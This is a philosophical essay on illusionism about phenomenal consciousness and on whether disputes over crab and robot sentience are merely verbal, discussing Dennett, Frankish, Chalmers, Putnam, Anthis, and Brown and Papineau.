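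Even a complete physiology would not always help. Dennett imagines that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste nerves so that sugar tastes salty to him. Chase gradually adapts, until he calls sugar sweet again and passes every test he passed before. Physiologists trace the recovery to a change in how his brain compares current tastes with remembered ones. Sugar could still give him the wrong quale, with his memories shifted to match it, or the comparison could happen before the quale arises, so that he has the old quale back. The physiological details fit both explanations. Chase can't tell which is right either, because in both cases he would sincerely report that sugar tastes as it always did.

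So if a quale is separate from a person's reactions to it, Chase does not know directly whether his own has changed, and outsiders with instruments may be able to judge better than he can. Chase's wife tells him instead that adding the dislike changes the experience. If she is right, the taste depends partly on his reactions and is not intrinsic. Dennett concludes that the concept of qualia is too confused to save, and that there are none. He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these have properties, but denies that any of the properties are special in the traditional ways.

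The story works well against anyone who thinks we cannot be mistaken about our own qualia over time. It is less effective against someone who claims to know only their present experience. Chase may doubt that this is the taste he knew six years ago and still be sure that he is tasting *this*. Dennett replies that there is little point in claiming to have this knowledge if nothing follows from it about what has changed in Chase or Sanborn. A realist about consciousness will say that something does follow, which is that the coffee has a taste for Chase. She may add that one of the two accounts of the surgery is true even if nobody can find out which. But a bystander could not have checked this, whereas one could have counted the people on Westminster Bridge.

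### From a spoon-bender to an argument

Many physicalists kept qualia but gave up the four traditional features. The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks this compromise fails. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares phenomenal consciousness to a man who appears to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that the man does it and revise physics, accept that he does it and look for a known force that would explain it, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it works. Dualists, who think that experience is not physical, take the first option and want to add something to the scientific picture. Most physicalists take the second and hope to explain phenomenal properties with the science we have. Illusionists take the third. They think that experiences have no such properties and try to explain why they seem to.

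One can set out the case for illusionism in four steps:

1. Phenomenal properties, as people find them in introspection, seem simple and private, and they resist physical explanation.
2. Physical processes in the brain can fully explain why people believe in these properties.
3. If causes unconnected with a thing fully explain why people believe in it, their belief is no evidence that it exists.
4. If something resists physical explanation and we have no good evidence for it, the best explanation is that it is an illusion.

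It follows that we should give up phenomenal properties and explain the belief in them instead.

One argument for illusionism is that if physical causes fully explain why people say they have felt qualities, then what people say gives us no reason to believe those qualities exist. Similarly, a family that believes in a ghost because of knocking at night loses its reason for the belief if a plumber shows that the hot-water pipes cause every knock, even though nobody has proved that the house has no ghost. Many opponents of physicalism accept that physical causes explain everything people say about their experiences. Their own zombie example supports the argument, because a zombie, which has no experiences, would insist as firmly as anyone that it has an inner life. Chalmers, who rejects illusionism, acknowledges that the argument has force.

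An a posteriori physicalist can reject the argument more easily. The pipes are unrelated to any ghost, but if pain is a brain state, then the brain state that makes a person believe she is in pain may be the pain itself. The third step then does not apply. In reply, Frankish introduces the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical property that people typically misrepresent, in introspection, as a phenomenal one. Illusionists think that experiences have these properties. Frankish argues that a physicalist who calls phenomenal properties real must mean something more than this, or she is like someone who calls psychokinesis real because people can fake it. But he cannot see what more she could mean once she has given up the idea that felt qualities are private, ineffable and intrinsic.

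A physicalist might say that she is talking about how pain feels, and that her phenomenal concept of pain explains why she can't describe this in other terms. Frankish replies that if her concept were only of "something or other that I can introspect", no one would doubt that the something was physical. The doubt arises because the concept is of a *feel*, so she must either explain how a feel can be physical or admit that the concept misrepresents her experience. Some physicalists accept that the gap in explanation will remain, and Frankish concedes that they can resist his argument this way. This leaves open whether they and the illusionists disagree about anything except words.

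The argument also requires that people could be wrong about their own experiences. Frankish asks us to imagine a creature that has phenomenal properties but no mental representation of them. It could not notice, remember or mention them, or do anything because of them. He infers that people know their phenomenal properties, if they have any, only by representing them, and that they could have the same representations without the properties. People cannot check whether they have the properties by introspecting again, because introspection is the method in doubt.

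### How a brain could produce the illusion

The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions. The psychologist Richard Gregory built a structure that looks exactly like a solid Penrose triangle, but only from one angle. Nicholas Humphrey, another psychologist, thinks something similar happens in the brain. In his view, neuroscientists looking at the relevant brain state from outside find nothing very remarkable, but the person whose brain it is can view it only from the one angle that makes it look impossible.

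The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to keep track of it. Attention is a complicated process in which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. The model leaves out the competing signals and depicts a single relation, "awareness", between a person and whatever she is attending to, as if awareness were a fluid substance. She relies on this model when she describes her own mind, so she sincerely reports an inner awareness that no set of neurons seems able to provide.

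Derk Pereboom compares introspection with seeing colours. A tomato looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, although arguably the surface has nothing like that quality and just reflects some wavelengths more than others. Pereboom thinks it is possible that people misrepresent their experiences in a similar way. He thinks this sounds less credible than the claim about tomatoes because we can check what we see with instruments or from another position, but we can't check what we introspect in those ways.

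These are sketches of how a false belief in phenomenal properties might arise. Frankish calls the task of completing them the "illusion problem", and thinks it should replace the hard problem. Psychologists and neuroscientists at least know how to work on this kind of problem. A solution would also have to explain why the illusion is so vivid, and the sketches explain this less well.

### Pain without phenomenal properties

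When a woman burns her hand, her nerves signal the damage, she can hardly think about anything else, she desperately wants the pain to stop, and she will be more careful with the stove. Illusionists accept that she is in a state with all these effects and knows that she is in it, so they do not say that she only imagines being in pain. They deny only that the state also has the simple felt quality it seems to have. Kammerer (2018) explains in *Can you believe it?* that her statement "I am in pain" can be true on this view if it is about this quasi-phenomenal state, but is false if she means that she has a phenomenal property.

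Frankish compares everyday talk about how experience feels to talk about a play. Lucy comes out of *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional anguish, not the actor's gestures, and it would be pedantic to correct her because there was no real anguish on the stage. The difference, he thinks, is that most people take the fiction about experience for fact. The comparison works less well for pain, because the audience has no reason to call a doctor for Lear, while someone in pain may need one. An illusionist has to explain that need by pointing to the state the person is really in. Whether that state could matter morally as much as pain seems to is a question for ethics.

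If zombies differ from people only in lacking phenomenal properties, illusionists must say that everyone is a zombie. But philosophers usually add that zombies have no inner life, which Frankish thinks is a mistake. He holds that having an inner life means being aware of one's own sensory states in a way that makes them seem phenomenal. A zombie would have that awareness too, since its brain works exactly as a person's does. On this view, people who imagine a zombie without an inner life are imagining a creature that cannot introspect as they can.

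### Can an experience merely seem to exist?

John Searle argues that appearance and reality can't differ in consciousness the way they do when a straight stick looks bent in water. In his view, if it seems to someone exactly as if she is having a conscious experience, then she is having one. Galen Strawson similarly says that seeming to feel pain is feeling it, and he has described people who deny such experience as apparently "out of their minds".

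Illusionists reply by distinguishing two senses of "seem". In the first, the stick seems bent even to a physicist who knows it is straight, because of how it looks to her. In the second, it may seem to her that the bank closes at five, which involves no look, only a representation of the bank that may be wrong. Illusionists use "seem" in the second sense. They hold that people represent their experiences as having phenomenal properties, and that a representation can be false whatever it is about. Searle's principle is trivially true if "seems" means "feels", but illusionists never said that we seem to have experiences in that sense.

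Critics reasonably find this account too thin, because a migraine is not much like an opinion. They argue that an illusion is itself an experience. Macbeth sees no real dagger, but he has a real experience of seeming to see one, and someone under an illusion of pain would need an experience of seeming to be in pain. Frankish agrees that illusionists would have explained nothing if the introspective state had a feel of its own, so he denies that it has one. Misrepresentation does not in general require experience, since a fuel gauge can read "full" when the tank is empty, though there is nothing it is like to be a gauge. Frankish also denies that the brain contains an inner spectator. He thinks that many separate systems produce the reactions such a spectator would have, and that only the person as a whole is under the illusion.

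The gauge example shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but a gauge's misreading doesn't grip anyone the way a migraine does. Frankish says that the illusion involves far more than a false belief, because it depends on many sensory states that set off thoughts, urges and emotions. He thinks that someone who knew all of this in detail could not clearly imagine these states occurring without an inner life like ours. He admits that this is easy to say, but a solution to the illusion problem would have to show that it is true.

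A related objection is that we may be certain of how things seem to us. A person who doubts that there is a green patch on the wall can say instead that there *seems* to be one, but she cannot sensibly retreat further and say that there seems to seem to be one. Frankish accepts that nobody corrects such reports, but he suggests, following Dennett, that her authority may be like a novelist's. Nobody corrects Dostoevsky about the colour of Raskolnikov's hair, because he invented that detail rather than observing it.

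Critics also ask how people could represent phenomenal properties so richly if nothing had ever had them. Joseph Levine suggests that when we think about what an experience is like, the quality itself is part of the thought. Frankish replies that putting iron filings into a thought would not make it a thought about iron. Some further mechanism would have to detect the quality and represent it, and illusionists could appeal to that mechanism without accepting the quality. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, raises a doubt about both sides. He points out that philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another. If these terms have no definite content, there may be no definite illusion for anyone to be under.

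### Is experience more certain than any argument?

G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than he could be of any premise in the sceptics' arguments. Chalmers similarly argues that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody does if illusionism is true, and that illusionism is therefore false. Like Moore, he does not need to find the mistake in his opponents' reasoning.

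Illusionists reply that "feel pain" can mean two things. The first is that people are in a state they hate and call pain, which is certain and which illusionists also believe. The second is that this state has phenomenal properties, which is much less clear, but this is the claim Chalmers needs to be certain. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to his critics, Frankish says that treating the second claim as given begs the question. The thing to be explained is what we call conscious experience, and the two sides dispute whether it involves phenomenal properties or only the illusion of them. Kammerer likewise argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that the crucial premise lacks the kind of support its defenders claim.

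Chalmers holds that the support comes from *acquaintance*. On his account, anyone who has a phenomenal property is in direct contact with it, without any representation that could be wrong. Frankish objects that to say or even think that she is in pain, a person has to form a representation, and that could be wrong. Her acquaintance would therefore do nothing to explain what she says. Chalmers can accept this and hold that acquaintance *justifies* her belief without causing it, so that she knows something her zombie twin only claims to know. This will satisfy someone who already believes in acquaintance, but it gives an illusionist no reason to believe in it.

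The comparison with Moore helps Chalmers less than it seems to. Physicists discovered that hands are mostly empty space, but nobody concluded that hands don't exist. Moore was certain that he had hands, not that any particular theory of hands was true. We may likewise remain certain that pain exists even if we learn very surprising things about its nature. This certainty counts strongly against the claim that there is no pain, but much less against the claim that pain lacks a property most people never named before they read philosophy.

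In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists have to be illusionists, and he keeps a form of illusionism himself, but he rejects physicalism. One of his reasons is that people formed their idea of the physical world from experience. He worries that if they have no rational basis for their judgements about experience, they lose the basis for their physics as well. A physicalist can answer that Galileo needed a working telescope, not a correct theory of telescopes. People may similarly be right about what they perceive but wrong about the nature of perceiving. This answer seems good enough for beliefs about stones and planets, but it relies on an account of perception that doesn't depend on how perception feels.

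### Why the idea seems absurd

Few philosophers accept illusionism. David Bourget and Chalmers ran the most recent PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, in 2020. About 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22% dualism, and 13% the theory that conscious states are identical with brain states. About 8% favoured panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. Fewer than 5% chose eliminativism, the closest option to illusionism, although Frankish avoids the name "eliminativism" because it suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is merely a theoretical mistake. This figure may slightly understate support for illusionism, since someone like Dennett could also have chosen functionalism. About 30% of respondents denied that there is a hard problem of consciousness.

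Many people find the claim that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion close to unintelligible, and Searle doubts that a sane person could hold it. Most illusions do not provoke this much resistance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, but nobody finds it hard to believe that they are equal. Kammerer thinks that illusionists also have to explain why their claim meets such resistance, and calls this the "illusion meta-problem". He argues that neither Graziano nor Pereboom does so. If our brains are built to misrepresent our experiences, the illusion will persist after we learn about it, as it does with the lines, but that does not explain why calling it an illusion sounds absurd.

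Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, offers a theory of introspection that might explain why people find the idea of an illusory experience contradictory. Roughly, he proposes that people are born with a naive theory of how minds get information, and that they use it without noticing whenever they introspect. According to this naive theory, being under an illusion means having an experience like the one you would have if the thing were really there. That definition fits illusions of daggers and bent sticks. Applied to pain, it implies that anyone under the illusion of pain has an experience just like pain, which would be pain. The idea of an illusory experience would therefore seem contradictory to people even if illusionism were true.

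If Kammerer is right, illusionists can say they expected their view to sound absurd. This protects the view from an objection but gives no one a reason to accept it, and realists can explain the same reaction more simply by saying that people can tell illusionism is false. An inborn illusion should be nearly universal, even among people who have never studied philosophy. Yet Sytsma and Machery concluded from their robot studies that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. Their evidence has gaps, but if they are right, it is a problem for Kammerer, and perhaps a bigger one for realists who think phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone. It fits better with Dennett's view that the illusion comes partly from ideas people have inherited from Descartes.

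Illusionists also disagree about how people come to believe wrongly that they have felt qualities. Kammerer's *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?* distinguishes "rich" illusions from "sparse" ones. In a rich illusion, introspection gives people an incorrect representation, like a map that shows a bridge that isn't there. In a sparse illusion, the representation is only incomplete, like a map that leaves out a river, and people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kammerer argues against the sparse accounts. The difference affects how stubborn the illusion should be, because it is easier to stop drawing a conclusion than to change what introspection represents.

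### What is left to ask about the crab

About two-thirds of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey thought that some fish are conscious, and about a third thought that flies are. If they meant phenomenal consciousness, an illusionist has to say they were wrong. She also has to deny that crabs are phenomenally conscious, which makes illusionism look like the most extreme scepticism possible about animal consciousness.

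Illusionists deny that people have felt qualities, just as they deny that animals do, but they can still make sense of the question of whether a shock hurts a crab. A biologist who asks this wants to know whether the crab is more like a woman with a burnt hand or more like a fuel gauge. In the illusionist's view, the woman has states that humans misdescribe as phenomenal, and the gauge does not. The question is then whether the crab has states of that kind. The argument for illusionism doesn't settle this, so an illusionist could think that such states are common in animals or that only humans have them.

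What an illusionist should say about crabs depends largely on whether the crab itself has to be under the illusion. Frankish says that having an inner life like ours consists in a form of introspective awareness that makes experience seem phenomenal. If an animal needs this awareness to be sentient, a crab that never represents its own states is not sentient, and the illusionist's position is close to Carruthers's 1989 view of animals. But the crab might have the kind of state that a human would misdescribe, without being able to describe it at all, just as a child can have measles without being able to recognise it. Illusionism itself does not favour either reading, so an illusionist who wants to make claims about crabs has to choose one and defend it.

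For an illusionist, there may also be no single state to look for. A realist thinks the crab either has or lacks one property, phenomenal consciousness. An illusionist thinks no such property unites what happens in a human with toothache, which includes signals of damage, a pull on attention, a strong dislike, effects on memory and learning, and the ability to notice and report all of this. The crab seems to have several of these in some form and may lack others. If neuroscientists discovered that one mechanism underlies the whole set in humans, the question about the crab would again have a fairly sharp answer. Otherwise, crabs may have some of what humans have, to some degree, and so may a great many other animals, because simple affective reactions are very old in evolution. An illusionist can narrow this group by counting only the features that matter for some purpose, such as explaining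 what people can report or deciding how to treat animals, but different purposes may pick out different features.

Dennett thought we should not try to settle such cases animal by animal. Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, describes Dennett's method as relying on the best available theory of consciousness, which must work for humans first. Birch objects that researchers do not agree on which theory is best. Rosenthal replies that disagreement does not show a theory to be wrong. That is true, but it gives little help to a biologist who has to choose a theory now. An illusionist with a good theory of human consciousness and a complete account of the crab's nervous system would expect to be able to say exactly which parts of human pain the crab shares, and would not expect any further fact about whether the crab really feels pain.

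## The charge that the dispute is only about words

Suppose two people know everything biologists could ever find out about the hermit crab, but one says the shock hurts the crab and the other says it does not. They might disagree about whether the crab feels pain, or only about when to use the word "hurt".

In 1907, William James described a quarrel about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. The quarrel was over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He is north, east, south and west of it in turn, but he never gets behind it, so the answer depends on what "going round" means. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020), Cohnitz points out that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. If the dispute about whether a crab is sentient is merely verbal,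 more experiments on crabs would not settle it, just as a closer look at the squirrel would not settle James's quarrel.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers offers a way to check. Roughly, he counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about what some word means and disagree about the subject only because of that. This is often hard to see directly, because people can rarely define the words they use. His test does without definitions:

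1. Ban the suspect word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the new disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If there is none, it was only about the word, with one exception.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the second. Chalmers excludes sentences that would produce that agreement only by settling how to use the banned word.

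Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, so their dispute is not only about words. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything near it. If they stop using the word "planet", they can disagree only about how astronomers ought to talk.

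The result depends on who is arguing. Philosophers have long disputed whether people could have free will if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. If two of them stop using the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone would deserve blame in such a world. Another two may agree about blame and everything else, in which case they disagree only about the words. So to tell whether a dispute over "The crab is in pain" is verbal, we need to know who disagrees and what else they believe.

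Words can matter even when a dispute is verbal. If a law protects "sentient" animals, a court may have to decide whether the word covers crabs, and many crabs' lives will depend on the decision. Chalmers makes the same point about "torture" and "marriage". But if the court already knows all about crabs, it is deciding only what the law covers.

### Two arguments about the crab

Ana is a realist about consciousness and thinks the shock hurts the crab. Ben thinks it doesn't. They agree about the crab's nerves and behaviour, so they try the test. They have to ban "hurt" and all related terms, including "pain", "feel", "experience" and "conscious". Otherwise Ana could restate her claim by saying that the crab is in pain, or that there is something it is like for the crab to receive the shock.

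Ana can still say that two creatures might be physically identical but differ in some other way. If Ben denies this, they have a real disagreement, stated without any of the banned words. But it is a different disagreement from the one about the crab, because Ben could change his mind about physical duplicates and still think that this crab lacks the extra thing. Ana might instead pinch her arm and say that the crab has *this*. But "this" stands in for "pain", so the ban should cover it too, and then Ana and Ben have no way to say what they disagree about.

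Carla and Dev are physicalists, and neither thinks the crab has anything beyond its physical and functional states. Carla applies "pain" to any state that marks damage and changes an animal's priorities. Dev applies it only to a state that does this using a cortex like ours. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label in such cases, here "pain-1" for Carla's and "pain-2" for Dev's. Carla and Dev agree that the crab has pain-1 and lacks pain-2, and they may also agree about what each state does and which drugs relieve it. They could still argue about which is *really* pain. Chalmers doesn't see what would depend on the answer, apart from facts about how people talk, and he thinks caring about it for its own sake would be fetishistic.

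Carla and Dev may also have a moral disagreement. Carla might think that pain-1 gives people a reason to be gentle with the crab, while Dev thinks it doesn't. They can state this disagreement using only the labels.

An a posteriori physicalist may object that the labels don't specify which state Carla's thought "this feeling" refers to when she has a toothache. The crab shares that feeling if the thought refers to pain-1, but not if it refers to pain-2, so perhaps either Carla or Dev is mistaken after all. But the fact that made one of them mistaken would be about how Carla's thoughts connect with her own brain. Carla and Dev already know which states the crab is in, so their dispute looks more like the one about Pluto than Ana and Ben's does.

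### When the words run out

The test doesn't work for words that can't be explained in more basic terms. In a language whose only descriptive word was "tall", two speakers who disagreed about whether a woman was tall would have nothing relevant to say once they banned the word, but they could still be wrong about her height. Chalmers thinks a few English words are like this. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian might agree about what a lie did and why someone told it, but disagree about whether it was wrong. If they gave up "wrong", "ought" and every other moral word, they could no longer state their disagreement, but few people would conclude that they were only arguing about vocabulary.

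Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock". His other examples are disputes about what exists and about which animals are conscious. Two people could agree on everything about a mouse except whether it has experiences. They could not explain their disagreement in simpler terms, but Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to call it verbal.

He distinguishes what people disagree about from the evidence they use. Suppose Ana infers that a crab hurts from the way it guards its wounds, and Ben doesn't believe that it guards them. A good video might end their argument, just as a fingerprint might end an argument about whether a man stabbed someone. But the man is accused of the stabbing, not of leaving a fingerprint. Likewise, Ana is a realist, so she treats the guarding as evidence that the crab hurts, not as what "It hurts" means.

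The worry is that anyone losing an argument could call a favourite word bedrock. Chalmers agrees that this is only rarely legitimate. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and use but not about whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word "car". He admits that a stubborn person could make the same move for "physicalism" as he makes for "conscious". He treats the two words differently largely because the dispute over "conscious", unlike the one over "physicalism", still seems to be about something when no other words are left to state it in.

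A deflationist can deny that it seems so, or deny that this counts for much. Chalmers cites Dennett, who thinks that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, what it can report and whether it has thoughts about its own states, any further question about its consciousness is empty. On his view, Ana and Ben have run out of words because they have nothing left to disagree about. Other opponents reject the idea of bedrock. They think we can explain "conscious" in terms of "see" as well as the reverse, and that no word in this web is more basic than the others. Chalmers says he has no conclusive argument against them.

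Ana can appeal to a more familiar case, that of a patient who learns before an operation that one drug will paralyse her and another will wipe her memory of the day. The patient asks whether it will hurt at the time. She already knows that she won't scream or remember, and she is hardly asking how the surgeon uses the word "hurt". A deflationist can say that she is asking whether her brain will go through what it goes through when she burns her hand, and that an anaesthetist can tell her. Her question is a good one on both accounts. But the deflationist's account works because we already know a great deal about what happens in humans who say that something hurts, and we lack that knowledge for the crab.

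Even if Chalmers is right that "conscious" is bedrock, some disputes about consciousness may have no answer. He calls a concept bedrock if it gives rise to some bedrock disputes, and the same concept might be vague in other cases. For example, it may be vague whether a very slight exaggeration is "wrong".

### Putnam's robot

Hilary Putnam thought that one famous question about consciousness had no answer until people made one up. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagines a robot called Oscar whose psychology is the same as a human's. The best psychological explanation of Oscar's behavior would involve the same states and laws as the best explanation of ours, which is a stronger condition than behaving as we do. When something looks red to Oscar, a switch inside him called flip-flop 72 is on. Putnam also supposes that physics could in principle explain the movements of human bodies, so Oscar is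 no more of a mechanism than we are. The question is whether Oscar has sensations or only states that do the same job.

Putnam looks at arguments on each side and finds them all bad. Some people say Oscar's jokes belong to his programmer, as the music on a record belongs to the band. But Oscar learns, and may invent jokes that surprise his programmer. Others say he can't be conscious because someone made him. Yet if we discovered that someone had made us, we would not conclude that we had never felt anything.

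The arguments in Oscar's favour do no better. Suppose that the sensation of red in humans is a brain process, P1, and that Oscar has a different process, P2, in its place. One could identify the sensation with P1, which Oscar lacks, or with the broader state of having either P1 or P2, which he has. Putnam complains that those who identify sensations with brain processes never explain how to choose. Carla and Dev have the same difficulty with the crab.

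Putnam uses a second story to argue against the view that Oscar either has sensations or doesn't, and that we can't find out which. Oscar and his fellow robots build machines of their own, which they call ROBOTS and regard as mere mechanisms. A robot philosopher who knows all about the parts and psychology of these machines wonders whether they really have sensations. Putnam thinks we can see that this philosopher isn't missing anything, and that we are in the same position when we wonder about Oscar. Our ability to imagine that Oscar has sensations doesn't show that "Oscar has sensations" is true or false. We also understand "The present King of France is bald", which Putnam thinks is neither true nor false because France has no king.

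Putnam concludes that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the claim that they are conscious has no truth value. If pressed, he would include them, because discriminating against someone for having a hard body seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

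The story about the ROBOTS persuades only readers who already doubt that Oscar has hidden sensations. If he does have them, he knows what he is wondering about, and his question about the ROBOTS is as good as ours about him. The failure of every argument also doesn't show that the question has no answer. Nobody can prove how many people stood on Westminster Bridge at a given moment in 1801, but there was a definite number. Putnam adds that he has seen no reason to believe in a property that could be hidden from someone who knew everything else. That is a better point, but a realist will reply that her own toothache gives her a reason to believe in one.

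The philosopher who commented on Putnam's paper found him "too ready to give robots the vote". He also suspected that if we met a talking robot like Oscar, we might helplessly accept it as one of us. If so, "decision" may be the wrong word. People who hear a dog howl with its paw in a door do not usually decide to regard it as in pain. They might have to decide about the crab, because its behaviour moves them less. But Putnam's decision is about whether to admit something to a linguistic community, which would not help them here because nobody proposes to admit crabs.

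### Anthis's six steps

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to more beings, tries to reach a similar result without any robots. He thinks that philosophers have spent too long trading intuitions about consciousness. Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, offers an argument in six steps:

1. Take the common definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" an entity, and the usual way of asking about it, as in "Is this entity conscious?"
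2. All of these definitions are imprecise.
3. The usual way of asking implies precision.
4. So the definitions don't fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could precisely sort all entities by whether, and how far, they have it.
6. So consciousness does not exist.

Anthis accepts that people have first-person experience, and that someone who attends to her own state and calls it conscious is referring to something. But he denies that there is a property that she might share with a crab or a computer program and that an ideal investigator could look for in them.

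Anthis (2018), in *What is sentience?*, illustrates what he means by precision with the definition of an even number as a multiple of two. A programmer could use this definition to write a program that sorts every whole number into even and not even. Nobody could write a program that used "something it is like to be that organism" to sort everything in the universe, because the programmer would not know what to tell the program to check for an insect, for example. Anthis therefore thinks that "Is an insect conscious?" is an impossible question, rather than a hard one like a long multiplication. He thinks the same about sentience in the narrow sense.

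Anthis also calls it incoherent to say that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious, since nobody has said what would make this true. If he is right, the probabilities that Chandaria and colleagues worked out for language models are not estimates of anything. He would replace the question of whether an entity is conscious with two others: what mental capacities it has, and which capacities we want to count as parts of consciousness. Scientists can investigate the first, but the second is for us to decide.

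Anthis uses an invented word to answer the objection that we don't need a definition because we have examples. He draws some circles, triangles and squiggles on a sheet of paper, points to one of them, and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody can tell which of the others are baltads, and more examples wouldn't help. If he had a secret definition, people could try to guess it from the examples, but he has none. He concludes that baltadness does not exist, although one baltad certainly does. Each person likewise has one clear example of something conscious, and there is no secret definition behind it.

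### Wet raincoats and real water

The fifth step sets a strict standard for whether a property exists. Mount Davidson in San Francisco is 282 metres high, and people who know its exact height may disagree about whether it is a mountain. So by Anthis's definition, the property of being a mountain does not exist. He accepts this, and also that wetness and brightness do not exist, because no amount of knowledge would settle whether a slightly damp raincoat is wet. He adds that they do exist in the everyday sense, as loose clusters of similar cases.

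Anthis's conclusion is much less startling than it sounds. If consciousness is unreal only in the way that wetness is, then a woman with a burnt hand can be in pain as surely as the sea is wet. Anthis can give "exist" any meaning he likes, and he is open about doing so. But if we apply Chalmers's test to his conclusion and ban the word "exist", he and a moderate realist may agree that some humans are clearly in pain and that "pain" has no sharp boundary. He suggests that readers who dislike his definition could take him to be asking whether consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be. This is a good question, but even if the answer is yes, the question about the crab would be empty only if the crab were one of the unclear cases.

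Anthis also gives a weaker version of the definition, on which an ideal investigator need only be able to sort the vast majority of entities. Mountains seem to pass this version easily, because nearly everything in the universe is clearly not a mountain. Anthis thinks consciousness fails even this version, because the definitions of consciousness settle nothing beyond a person's own case. So the argument depends more on the claim that examples cannot fix what a word applies to than on what "exist" means.

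For some words, examples do seem to be enough. People learned "water" from rivers, rain and wells. The liquid in them was nearly all H2O, although, as with gold, nobody yet knew its nature. In the 1970s Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. He argued that this liquid would not be water, and that an English traveller who called it water in 1750 would have been wrong, although nobody could have shown this at the time. If he was right, people can use examples to refer to a kind of thing before they know its nature, and discover later what belongs to it.

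The shapes on the paper are different, because no underlying property groups the baltad with some of the other shapes and not the rest. Anthis knows Putnam's example but prefers to compare consciousness with "star", which people once applied to every small bright thing in the night sky. Astronomers later narrowed the word to balls of plasma, which excluded the planets. He thinks they changed the word as they learned more, rather than discovering that planets had never been stars, and he thinks the same of "gold". This is plausible for "star", since the small bright things were of several kinds, but less plausible for "water", because hardly anyone thinks that chemists *chose* to exclude the liquid on Twin Earth.

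Which comparison suits consciousness depends on what the examples have in common, and definitions can't settle that. In a footnote, Anthis imagines that neuroscientists find a single circuit shared by all awake adults. When they switch it off for a moment, people report that everything is the same except that it no longer feels like anything to be them. When engineers build the circuit into a machine, the machine begins to say it has experiences, and no other circuit has this effect. Anthis says his argument would still be correct in that case but would matter much less in practice, and he thinks the case extremely unlikely. He may be right, but then the important part of his view is a prediction about the brain, which the six steps do not support.

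The comparison with water doesn't guarantee an answer about the crab either. Samples of water share one structure that stands out, whereas human pains share a rough role in guiding behaviour, a more detailed pattern of processing and a type of nerve cell. A crab might share some of these and not others. Papineau has argued for this kind of reason that our concept of pain may not settle whether an octopus feels pain.

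### Caloric, stars and "conscious"

Illusionists and a posteriori physicalists both believe that everything in the concrete world is physical, and they can agree about every neuron. Yet illusionists deny that anyone is phenomenally conscious, while a posteriori physicalists say that most people are, most of the time. Brown and Papineau argue in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* that neither side is right, because nobody has settled exactly what "conscious" requires and the two sides make the word precise in different ways.

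They use two episodes from the history of science. Caloric was supposed to be a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. When physicists found that heat is a form of motion, not a fluid, they said that there was no caloric. Early astronomers thought that the stars sat in great spheres that turned around the earth. When later astronomers found that there were no spheres, they said that people had been wrong about the stars, not that there were no stars.

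An illusionist thinks consciousness is like caloric, because being non-physical is part of what "conscious" means. An a posteriori physicalist thinks it is like the stars, and that people merely had a false belief about it. Studying the concept more closely may not show who is right, since Brown and Papineau doubt that even the historical words had such definite meanings. They think nothing in the earlier use of either word ruled out physicists announcing that caloric had turned out to be energy of motion, or astronomers announcing that there were no stars, only distant sources of light.

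They also explain why such gaps should be common. A concept has to pick out something in the actual world, and it can fail to do so because it contains too little information. If someone points at a shoe and says "that", she might mean this shoe, shoes in general, or leather. A concept can also contain too much. If every belief people had about stars were part of the concept, one mistaken belief would leave it with nothing to apply to. Between these extremes, people can leave a great deal undecided without causing problems. Chemists have never needed to say whether having a nucleus is part of the concept of an atom, because all atoms have one, and the concept picks out the same things either way.

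Something similar happened with consciousness, according to Brown and Papineau. People picked out conscious states by pointing to examples and describing them as inner states open to introspection. Until the later twentieth century, most thinkers were also confident that these states were non-physical, so they had no reason to ask whether being non-physical was part of the meaning of "conscious". Physicalists now have to decide whether it is, and past use of the word doesn't settle the question. Dualists don't have to decide, because if conscious states are non-physical, the word picks out the same states either way.

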